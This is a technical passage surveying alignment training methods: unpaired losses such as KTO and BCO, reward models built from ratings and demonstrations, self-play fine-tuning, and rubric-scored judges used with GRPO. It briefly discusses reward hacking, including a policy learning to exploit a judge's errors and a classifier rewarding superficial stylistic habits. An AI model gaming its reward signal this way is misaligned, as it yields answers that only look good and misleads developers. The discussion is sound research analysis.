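A bound is useful only if it is fairly tight. At the start of training, when $a$ and $b$ are zero, the cross-entropy terms add up to 1.39, while the DPO loss is 0.69. The gap comes from the extra terms $e^{-a}$ and $e^{b}$. Jung and colleagues reduce it by subtracting a constant $\delta$ from every implicit reward. This shift cancels out of the difference $a-b$, so the bound still holds. The best shift for a single pair is the midpoint, $(a+b)/2$. Without pairs, BCO uses the midpoint between the average reward of good answers and that of bad ones, smoothed over recent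 batches.

The shift has a drawback. Suppose training has lowered the probability of both answers, so that $a = -2$ and $b = -6$. With $\beta = 1$, the good answer now has only 14% of its original probability.

| Loss | Value at $a=-2$, $b=-6$ |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no shift | 2.13 |
| Cross-entropy, shift of −4 | 0.25 |
| DPO | 0.02 |

Nearly all of the 2.13 is a penalty for the drop in the good answer's probability. The shift removes most of that penalty, which brings BCO closer to DPO but also means that, like DPO, it does less to discourage likelihood displacement. KTO's reference point cannot fall below zero, so a good answer counts as a gain only if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does.

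The bound also assumes that the good and bad answers come from the same mix of prompts. To correct for different mixes, Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether its answer was marked good or bad. They then multiply the loss on each bad answer by the odds that its prompt came from the good set. A bad answer to a coding prompt with a 20% chance of coming from the good set gets a weight of $0.2/0.8$, or 0.25, while a bad answer to a letter-writing prompt with an 80% chance gets a weight of 4.

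They tested both corrections on helpfulness ratings, marking answers rated 5, the top score, as good and all others as bad. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with plain cross-entropy beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers 12.2% of the time. The figure was 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the weights and 16.2% with both. The theory predicts this order, but the differences are small and come from one small model.

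The weighting also gives the least weight to complaints about the tasks the model does worst, which a developer would most want to act on. Jung and colleagues also tried leaving the bad answers alone and reweighting the good ones to match. This worked best on one of three datasets but did worse than no weighting on another.

Neither version corrects for differences between raters. When a strict person marks one answer and a lenient person marks another, the difference in leniency no longer cancels out, and BCO's single shift for the whole dataset can't remove it.

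### Mislabelled answers and hard ones

KTO and BCO differ most in how they treat an answer whose mark conflicts with its score. Let $u$ be the implicit reward of a good answer minus the reference point (for BCO, minus the shift). With $\beta$ and the weights set to 1, the size of the push that raises the answer's log-probability is

$$\text{KTO:}\quad \sigma(u)\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{cross-entropy:}\quad 1-\sigma(u)$$

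| Good answer's score relative to the reference point | KTO | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 above | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 above | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 below | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 6 below | 0.0025 | 0.998 |

Cross-entropy and KTO both do little to raise the score of a good answer that is already well above the reference point. For a good answer that scores 6 below it, cross-entropy's gradient is about 400 times as large as KTO's. The ratio is the same for a bad answer that scores 6 above the reference point, where both methods lower the score.

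Every answer starts training with a score of zero, so an answer marked good can fall to −6 only if the rest of the data pushes it down. This can happen when the mark is wrong. If a user accidentally pressed thumbs-up on a rude answer, thousands of other examples will train the policy against rudeness and lower that answer's score. As the score falls, KTO gives the mistaken mark almost no weight, while cross-entropy gives it more.

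But the answer may also be right and unusual. A correct proof by an unfamiliar method may look like the many bad proofs in the data, so its score falls in the same way. KTO ignores that example too, although it is probably one of the most useful in the dataset. The loss depends only on the mark and the score, so it cannot distinguish a mistake from a hard case. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may underfit for this reason, and suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more passes through the data. They expect DPO to do better when preference data contain few errors and contradictions.

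A smaller $\beta$ helps by making the fading much slower. With the common setting of 0.1, the log of the probability ratio has to fall 60 below its reference level before KTO's push becomes negligible, compared with 6 for a setting of 1. Over an answer of 300 tokens (words or parts of words), a fall of 60 is an average of 0.2 per token, which lowers each token's probability by about 18%. A fall of 6 over the whole answer leaves KTO's push at 0.23 and cross-entropy's at 0.65, ignoring a factor of $\beta$ that both share. The extreme contrast in the table is therefore less common in practice than the setting of 1 suggests.

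The two losses also behave differently when people disagree about an answer. Suppose 60% of people mark it good and 40% mark it bad. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability of a good mark is 0.6, which puts the answer's score 0.41 above the reference point. KTO's average loss is $0.6 - 0.2\,\sigma(u)$, which keeps falling as the score rises, so training keeps raising the score. In effect, KTO treats the minority's marks as errors, which is sensible if the 40% marked the answer bad by mistake, but not if they disliked it.

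The experiments conflict on which loss is better. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's value function with the logarithm that cross-entropy uses, scores fell by 11 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. Jung and colleagues found the opposite with marks made from ratings. On all three datasets, BCO improved both models they trained, while KTO failed to improve the smaller model on two.

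Two differences may explain this. First, the KTO team kept their own reference point when they tried the logarithm, and Jung and colleagues also found cross-entropy weak until they added their shift. Second, Jung and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a fifth of what the KTO team recommends for KTO. Neither team trained on data with a known share of wrong marks, which would directly test KTO's supposed advantage.

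### Pointwise losses that still use pairs

DPO's gradient also stays large when the model's scores conflict with a label, so KTO's gradient shrinks in that case because of the shape of its loss, not because it lacks pairs. Developers can choose the shape of the loss and the type of data separately. Two methods, for example, apply pointwise losses to paired data.

Noise contrastive alignment, or NCA, is the method of Chen and colleagues. It trains the policy to tell whether an answer came from an ideal model or from the reference model. For a preferred answer with implicit reward $a$ and a rejected one with implicit reward $b$, the loss is

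$$-\log\sigma(a) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-a) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-b)$$

The first term pushes the preferred answer's probability up, and the second, which has half the weight, pushes it down. They balance when $\sigma(a) = 2/3$, or $a = \log 2$. With $\beta = 1$, the two terms therefore add least to the loss when the preferred answer's probability has doubled. They add more if that probability falls instead, whatever happens to the rejected answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, preferred answers became more likely under NCA and less likely under DPO. They recommend NCA for mathematics and coding, where the preferred answer is often correct and worth staying close to.

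*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces APO-Zero, which has the loss $-\sigma(a) + \sigma(b)$. Apart from a constant, this is KTO's loss with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero, so its gradient shrinks in the same way. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library also lists a version of APO-Zero for unpaired marks.

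D'Oosterlinck and colleagues object that an answer a rater considers good can still be worse than what the model already writes. This objection applies to every method that trains a model to make good answers more likely. If the model's answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, training it to imitate answers worth 8 may make it worse. The worry is realistic because about 80% of the winning answers in the UltraFeedback dataset came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they were training.

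To test this, they compared APO-Zero with APO-Down, which lowers the probability of both answers but lowers the rejected one's more. They trained Llama on the UltraFeedback answers and on a second dataset in which GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, had revised Llama's own answers. The scores are average changes in percentage points on a benchmark of hard questions with known answers.

| Source of the winning answers | APO-Zero | APO-Down |
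|---|---|---|
| Mostly weaker models | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Revisions by a stronger model | +2.9 | −5.2 |

On a later version of the benchmark, APO-Zero improved the model on both datasets, but APO-Down was again better with the weaker answers and much worse with the revisions. To decide whether a model should imitate an answer marked "good", the developer therefore also needs to know how good the model already is, and the same mark can become misleading as the model improves.

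### Where no pairs exist

Some developers train on good or bad marks because they have no pairs of responses. *ToolRec* (2026) describes a system that suggests queries to users of an on-device assistant. The only feedback is whether a user clicks a suggestion, and collecting two labelled responses to the same input from a live service is impractical. The system therefore trains with a weighted form of KTO, counting clicked suggestions as good and ignored ones as bad.

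An ignored suggestion is weak evidence that it was bad, because the person may have been in a hurry or not have noticed it. *ToolRec* therefore computes two weights for each example, one from the user's behaviour and one from the suggestion's usefulness to the system. A click receives the larger weight and an ignored suggestion the smaller, so an ignored suggestion counts heavily only when both weights are large. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.3, a click counts for 0.9 and an ignored suggestion for 0.3.

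*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write like a particular person without anyone marking answers as good or bad. The only data available for that person is their past writing, with no rejected alternatives, so the method treats their texts as good and other people's as bad, then trains with BCO's loss.

Much of what other people write is perfectly acceptable to the target user, however. A good headline has features that nearly everyone wants, and a model that learned to avoid everything in other people's headlines would unlearn how to write one. Ma and colleagues therefore estimate the overlap between the user's preferences and everyone else's as a fraction $\alpha$, and subtract its effect:

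$$\mathcal{L} = L^{+}_{\text{user}} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\max\big(0,\; L^{-}_{\text{others}} - \alpha\, L^{-}_{\text{user}}\big)$$

Here $L^{+}$ is the average loss from treating texts as good, and $L^{-}$ is the average loss from treating them as bad. An $\alpha$ of 0.3 means assuming that 30% of what other people wrote would also suit the user. The method uses the user's own texts to estimate how much penalizing that part would add to the loss, then subtracts that amount. If $\alpha$ is zero, the method treats everything other people wrote as bad.

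The method consistently outperformed the alternatives, including ordinary KTO and BCO, on five tasks such as writing headlines and product reviews. The scores measured how many words and phrases the output shared with what the person had written. That is a reasonable test of imitation, but the people never judged whether they liked the results.

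## Reward models built from ratings, labels and demonstrations

KTO and BCO train the policy directly on marked answers. Fitting a separate reward model adds a step, but developers can then use the model to score answers that nobody has judged. This lets them pick the best of several answers to a user's question, or grade the policy's latest answers during training. A policy's implicit reward can also score new answers, but apparently less well. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin and colleagues, 2026) found that implicit rewards rely more than separate reward models on superficial details of wording, and often generalize worse, even on data similar to the training set.

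Developers can train a separate reward model as an ordinary classifier, fit it to ratings, or derive it from examples of good answers, instead of having it learn from score differences.

### Classifying one answer at a time

The Bradley-Terry formula suits chess players, who each play many games. Chatbots on a public leaderboard are also compared many times: one had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. But Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that an answer in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. That is far too few to estimate a separate score for each answer, so a reward model works only because it learns which features of a text go with winning. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn the true score differences this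 way with the Bradley-Terry loss, given enough data and a smooth enough reward. But they see no reason why only that loss should work.

They argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which answer best-of-$n$ picks, so the model doesn't need to predict how often people would prefer one answer to another.

Best-of-$n$ depends only on the order of the scores, but training with a KL penalty also depends on their spacing. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give any of three answers, and $\beta$ is 1. If the answers score 0, 1 and 2, the best policy gives the top answer 67% of the time. If they score 0, 1 and 5, the order is the same, but the best policy gives the top answer 98% of the time.

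Sun and colleagues instead split each comparison into two examples, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train a classifier to predict the label from the prompt and one answer. The reward is the log of the predicted odds, so an answer with a predicted 80% chance of being a winner scores $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.4. A classifier that labels both answers correctly also orders them correctly, so its error rate on pairs can't exceed the sum of its error rates on winners and losers. BCO relies on a similar bound, but for the policy's implicit reward.

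This method drops the loss on the score difference but still takes its labels from comparisons. One advantage over ratings is that each prompt contributes one winner and one loser, so a classifier can't predict the label from the prompt's difficulty.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that matches the labels will usually match the true order, but the proof requires nearly perfect labels. The model has to match more than 98% of the labels to guarantee the right order on even half of all pairs, and no model can do that if people mislabel more than 2% of pairs. The evidence for the classifier therefore comes from experiments.

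The team ran more than 12,000 experiments. Six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without imitation training) answered prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing "golden" reward model labeled the answers in place of humans, with simulated mistakes that were more common when two answers had similar scores. The team then trained small reward models on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a text. One was a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other two were classifiers, a neural network and a collection of decision trees. Each reward model chose the best of 500 new answers, and the golden model scored that choice.

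With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley-Terry did better than the classifiers when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and worse when more were. With the simulated labeler's reliability fixed at a moderate level, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a mismatch between the formula and the labels can't explain why Bradley-Terry did worse in these cases.

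Human labels probably contain enough errors to favour the classifiers. The contractors who labelled data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and people made mistakes independently, at least 16% of the labels would be wrong. But some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste, which the simulation did not include. The experiments also tested only the order of the scores, and only with small models on fixed embeddings. Developers usually retrain a whole language model as the reward model and then use it for reinforcement learning, where the spacing between scores matters too.

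Neither the classifier nor the Bradley-Terry loss requires two answers to the same prompt, so Sun and colleagues also tried comparing answers to different prompts, which produced better reward models. Two answers that a model writes to one prompt are often about equally good, so the label is close to random. When they paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model. When they paired the best answer with the worst, comparing across prompts had little advantage. The golden model could score any answer to any prompt on one scale, but a person may not be able to say whether a good poem is better than a good explanation of tax law.

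### Ratings and ordered levels

A reward model can also predict a rating directly, most simply by regression. The model may then score an answer highly only because the prompt was easy or the raters were lenient. Regression also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although people may use the lower and upper parts of a scale differently.

*Ordinal regression* uses only the order of the levels during training. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, applied it to the reactions of people using chatbots. They started from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations, and had a language model classify what each user wrote after receiving an answer. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, 82% expressed no view of the answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues discarded the unclear cases and sorted the rest into four levels:

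1. The user rejects the answer.
2. The user corrects an error.
3. The user engages with the answer, for example by asking a relevant follow-up question.
4. The user expresses satisfaction.

Few people say they are satisfied, so most positive labels must come from indirect signs. A follow-up question is weak evidence of quality, because people also ask one when an answer is unclear or incomplete.

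The final dataset has about 186,000 answers. For each one, the reward model estimates the chance that its level $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss treats these as three yes-or-no predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\,\log P(y>k) + \mathbb{1}(y\le k)\,\log\big(1-P(y>k)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the three probabilities:

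$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This is the average predicted level, so the score treats the levels as equally spaced even though the loss does not. An answer that half of users would reject and half would love gets 2.5, the same as one equally likely to be rated level 2 or level 3.

A small share of wrong labels had a large effect. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and the pipeline at first counted those refusals as bad answers. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. With the correction, the share of test pairs in which a 4-billion-parameter reward model scored the proper refusal higher than an unsafe answer rose from 28.5% to 90.4%. But the model also began to score refusals too highly. On harmless requests, it scored the helpful answer higher 72% of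 the time, down from 97%.

Peng and colleagues compared their larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, with eight existing reward models, most trained on preference pairs. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Test | WildReward | Eight existing models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 84.8–95.1 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 71.5–80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard (misleading style) | 69.7 | 42.1–62.8 |
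| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 59.2–64.6 |
| PPE, correct answers | 65.6 | 60.6–64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 59.7–70.2 |

WildReward did best where one answer was factually right and was only average at predicting human preferences, which is a little surprising for a model trained on users' reactions. The comparison with existing reward models doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because Peng and colleagues started from Qwen3, a newer language model than those behind the existing reward models, and did not train a Bradley-Terry model on the same base.

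Ratings should have a clearer advantage when developers compare scores across prompts, because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves each prompt's overall level undetermined. Peng and colleagues tested this on 948 held-out conversations by measuring how often an answer that pleased its user outscored one that displeased a different user. WildReward did significantly better than the conventional models, but the test labels came from the same pipeline as its training labels. Some requests also attract complaints however good the answer is, and a model can score well on this test by recognizing those requests.

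Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and DPO trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using ArmoRM, an existing reward model. This stage reintroduced a score difference, because DPO's loss depends on one. They did not try reinforcement learning, which would have used the scores themselves, because it was expensive and hard to keep stable.

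### Predicting a distribution over grades

WildReward's score does not distinguish an answer that is reliably average from one that divides opinion. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces a reward model that keeps this information by giving each answer a probability for every grade from 1 to 9. The method prompts a language model for a grade and reads off the probabilities of the nine digits, so it needs no new output layer.

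The training data are still preference pairs. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the grade distributions of the winning and losing answers, the predicted chance that the winner gets the higher grade is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sum_{s=2}^{9} p_w(s) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p_l(t)$$

and training raises this probability. If grades could take any value and each followed a Gumbel distribution of the same shape, the formula would reduce to Bradley-Terry. The new model is therefore more general, because an answer's distribution can be wide, narrow or have two peaks.

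The prediction no longer depends on the difference between two scores. Suppose one answer always gets a 5, while another gets a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4. The second answer wins 60% of the time, although its average grade is only 4. The model can even represent a cycle. Imagine three answers whose grades are equally likely to be any of the numbers shown:

| Answer | Possible grades | Beats |
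|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B, in 5 of 9 cases |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C, in 5 of 9 cases |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A, in 5 of 9 cases |

This flexibility disappears when developers use the model, because they need one number per answer and the method takes the average grade. All three answers in the cycle then score 5, and in the earlier example the answer that usually wins gets the lower score.

The team trained models on 130,000 comparisons, and their 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks. GPT-4o, the strongest earlier system in their comparison, averaged 71.3%. In a fairer test of the loss, the team replaced it with the Bradley-Terry loss and kept everything else the same, including the language model. Accuracy fell by a modest 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

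Comparisons alone still don't determine what a grade of 7 means. The team therefore added labels of good, normal or bad to some answers and trained the model to put its probability on grades 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3 respectively. In the first version, when the two answers had different labels, every grade in the right range counted equally, so training no longer pushed the better answer towards the top of its range and the worse one towards the bottom. The team fixed this by widening the set of grade combinations that training rewards.

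The labels improved calibration more than accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model's average on the four benchmarks slipped from 74.2% to 73.9%, but its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. The team suspected that their general labels, which came mostly from an AI model, were too coarse. On role-playing conversations with more careful labels, a smaller model's overall score rose from 68.1 to 70.2, while a Bradley-Terry model with a fixed margin scored 67.9.

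Some methods called "ordinal" still use the score difference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which people compare two answers and say whether the better one is slightly or significantly better. Developers had previously handled such data with hand-picked numbers. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring a margin of 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the cut-off points from the data.

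Suppose the learned cut-offs are 0.5 and 2, with −0.5 and −2 for when the second answer is better. If the first answer scores one point more than the second, the model gives a 27% chance that people will call the first significantly better and a 35% chance that they will call it slightly better. The remaining 38% covers a tie or a preference for the second answer. Adding 10 to both scores changes none of these figures, so this is still a pairwise loss. It uses more of what people said, and the model's predictions on new data were within one level of the true strength about 85% of the time.

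### Learning a reward from good examples

Companies often have examples of good answers, such as conversations with their best support staff, but no ratings or comparisons. The aim of *inverse reinforcement learning* is to infer a reward from examples of good behaviour. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) do this with a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator's answers from the model's.

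If $D(y \mid x)$ is the predicted probability that the demonstrator wrote answer $y$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{D(y\mid x)}{1-D(y\mid x)}$$

If the classifier is perfect and is trained on equal numbers of demonstrator and model answers, this reward is the log of how many times likelier the demonstrator is than the model to write that answer. An answer that the demonstrator gives four times as often as the model has $D = 0.8$ and a reward of 1.4. The classifier scores one answer at a time, so the method uses neither human comparisons nor a loss on a score difference.

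The obvious alternative is to train the model to imitate the examples. Imitation heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything the demonstrator wrote, so a small model that can't reproduce every kind of answer may spread its probability too widely and write some poor answers. Training against the classifier penalizes the model for writing things the demonstrator wouldn't. In the full version, developers retrain the classifier as the model improves, but this is unstable and takes a lot of compute. Sun and van der Schaar train the classifier only once.

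The main concern is reward hacking. If experts or a stronger model wrote the examples, the classifier can identify them by a favourite verb or a formatting habit, which has little to do with quality. The risk grows as the model improves, because fewer real differences remain between its outputs and the examples.

They solve this by leaving the demonstrator's answers out of the classifier's training data. They first train the model to imitate the examples, then train the classifier to distinguish the improved model's answers from the original model's. Both sets of answers come from the same underlying model, so they differ mainly in what the imitation training changed. The improved model then writes several answers, and the classifier picks the one that looks least like the original model's work. This assumes that moving further in the direction of the imitation training keeps making answers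 better. If imitation also taught the model a bad habit, the classifier will reward that too.

Sun and van der Schaar tested the method with GPT-2 on harmlessness and with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on helpfulness. Both models are very small by current standards. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results. The table shows how often best-of-$n$ with the new reward won and lost; the rest were ties.

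| Task | Opponent | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Imitation only | 67.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness | Best-of-$n$ with Bradley-Terry | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness | Imitation only | 93.2% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness | Best-of-$n$ with Bradley-Terry | 31.8% | 38.3% |

The reward clearly improves on imitation. Compared with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preference pairs, it did better on harmlessness and worse, by a smaller margin, on helpfulness. GPT-4 may also favour answers that resemble its own, which would help a reward built from its demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites recent research in which demonstrations outperformed pairwise preference data, but the comparison above agrees with that research only on harmlessness.

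### Why SPIN still uses a difference

SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, also learns from demonstrations, but it has no separate reward model. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game between two versions of one language model. The older version answers each prompt in the dataset, and the newer version learns to distinguish those answers from the demonstrations. The newer version then takes the older one's place in the next round.

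Let $y$ be the demonstration, $y'$ the older version's answer, $p_t$ the older version and $p$ the one in training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and the older version as the reference model. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a toolkit for training language models, calls the two losses identical.

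Every loss function that SPIN allows takes the score difference as its input, as DPO's does. Chen, Deng and colleagues still call the two methods "fundamentally different", partly because SPIN allows loss functions other than the logistic loss. Only a linear loss would split into a separate term for each answer. They decided against it because training could then lower the loss without limit by pushing the score of the model's own answer towards minus infinity. With the logistic loss, the gradient shrinks towards zero once the difference is large.

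In theory, SPIN's game ends only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, so the model cannot surpass its examples. In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. One round roughly matched DPO with 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4, and two rounds beat it. By contrast, further imitation of the same data added less than one point. OpenAI's models generated the dialogues in the dataset, although Chen, Deng and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human. The experiments show that a weaker model can learn more from a stronger one's answers, but they do not test how well SPIN works with human writing.

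SPIN pairs demonstrations with answers from a model already trained to imitate them. Sun and van der Schaar considered this combination the most vulnerable to reward hacking. The risk is probably smaller for SPIN because its goal is to make the model write like the demonstrator. Copying the demonstrator's habits does little harm to that goal, but it would distort the scores of a reward model meant to measure quality.

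### Finding a reward inside a language model

A more radical proposal is that developers don't need to train a reward model at all. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward equivalent to one that inverse reinforcement learning would find. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a similar result for models trained to imitate example answers, and *LC-ERD* (2026) sets out the derivation.

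Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the logit of token $a$ after the text $s$. The model turns logits into probabilities by

$$\log \pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}$$

Reinforcement learning has an equation of the same form. There, $Q$ is the total reward that an expert can expect after taking an action, including a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and $V$ is the total it can expect before choosing. If the logits are an expert's $Q$, the reward for one token is $Q$ minus the value of the text that follows from it, $s'$:

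$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s') = \log \pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

Adding up these rewards over a whole answer shows what they measure. Each $V$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first and last. If the value after the final token is zero, the total is

$$\sum r = \log \pi(y\mid x) + V(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the total reward ranks answers by how likely the model is to write them.

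The proof is sound, but it assumes that the people who wrote the training text are experts whose behaviour reveals what is good. A common misconception gets a high reward because people often repeat it. Long answers also get low totals. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token answer has a log-probability of −14 and a 100-token answer has −69. The assumption of expertise is more reasonable for a model trained on carefully chosen examples, as in *Beyond Imitation*, which also proves that the recovered reward gets more accurate as the model gets closer to the expert.

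The rewards for single tokens might still help training by indicating which part of an answer was good, but they are less well defined than the total. Adding the same number to every logit at one position leaves all the probabilities unchanged but moves reward between neighbouring tokens. Next-token training doesn't determine that number, so two models that produce identical text can assign different rewards to the same token.

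## Scoring answers against written criteria

The methods described so far infer what makes an answer good from what people chose, marked or wrote. Developers can instead write down the requirements as a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model check each answer against it. A language model that grades answers, with or without a rubric, is called a *judge*.

One reason to use written criteria is that a comparison records which answer won but not why. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that many public datasets don't document the standards their annotators applied. A reward model has to infer the reason, and it may learn to favour length when the annotators cared about accuracy. If a developer later wants brief answers for a customer-service chatbot, the usual remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. People can read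 a written criterion before training starts and correct it by editing a sentence. They can also write different criteria for each prompt, since a question about a drug dose and a request for a condolence letter call for different things.

Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to score answers by whatever principle a user supplies. They wrote one principle for safety questions: refuse harmful requests, don't refuse harmless ones, and decline gently while offering alternatives. They used this principle and 2,000 prompts, but no new preference data, to train the language model Qwen3-8B. The resulting model refused slightly fewer harmless requests than a copy trained with a conventional reward model, and more of its necessary refusals offered constructive help. The conventional reward model was not given these goals, so the experiment mainly shows how easily a developer can specify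 a new one.

The judge's performance can depend on how a principle is worded. Yu and colleagues tested several principles on pairs containing a short correct answer and a long, well-formatted wrong one. The judge did much better when the principle ranked accuracy above length than when it gave them equal importance. A principle that only listed accuracy and detail as goals could work worse than the vague instruction "Good responses are preferred". The judge did best when the principle also included a rule for handling conflicts between the goals.

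### From criteria to a score

People, another language model or the judge itself can write the criteria, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Hiring experts to write a separate rubric for every prompt is expensive, so developers often have a language model write each rubric from the prompt and a good reference answer.

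*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The rubric, written by GPT-4o, gives five points for using the right formula, five for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and four for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. Three smaller items reward details of the working, and an answer loses a point if it doesn't mention the risk of overcorrection.

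A rubric can repeat mistakes from the prompt or the reference answer. A chemistry question in the same collection asks how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility, and its rubric gives four points for explaining what immulcifiers do.

The judge usually marks each criterion as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks with this formula:

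$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion's description fits the answer and 0 if not. Criteria that describe wanted content have positive weights, and those that describe faults have negative weights. An answer therefore earns points for including wanted content and for avoiding faults, and the score always lies between 0 and 1.

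Suppose a rubric has three items for content the answer should include, with weights 5, 3 and 2, and one item for a dangerous error, with weight −4. The absolute values of the weights add up to 14.

| Answer | Points for content | Points for avoiding the error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the first and third criteria, no error | 7 | 4 | 11/14 = 0.79 |
| Meets all three criteria, makes the error | 10 | 0 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
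| Says nothing of use, no error | 0 | 4 | 4/14 = 0.29 |

The useless answer still gets 0.29, and the complete answer with the dangerous error scores almost as high as the safe but incomplete one. If the error should make any answer score below a useless one, its penalty has to be larger than 10, the total weight of the wanted content. With a weight of −12, the complete but dangerous answer scores 10/22 and the useless one 12/22.

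Gunjal and colleagues call this kind of weighted sum *explicit aggregation*. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one grade from 1 to 10. This saves developers from choosing numerical weights, but they can no longer trace the grade to particular criteria.

Judges also make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. They also found that a policy can learn to exploit a judge's errors.

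### How training uses the score

Developers usually train the policy on these scores with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores each one. GRPO then computes each answer's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the average score in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

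With the rubric above, suppose four answers score 4, 6, 9 and 11 out of 14. The average is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 2.7, so the advantages are −1.30, −0.56, 0.56 and 1.30. Training raises the probability of the answer that scored 9. If the other three had scored 11, 12 and 14, training would have lowered that probability. The reward is absolute, because the judge scores each answer without seeing the others, but the training step is relative, because it compares each score with the group's average.

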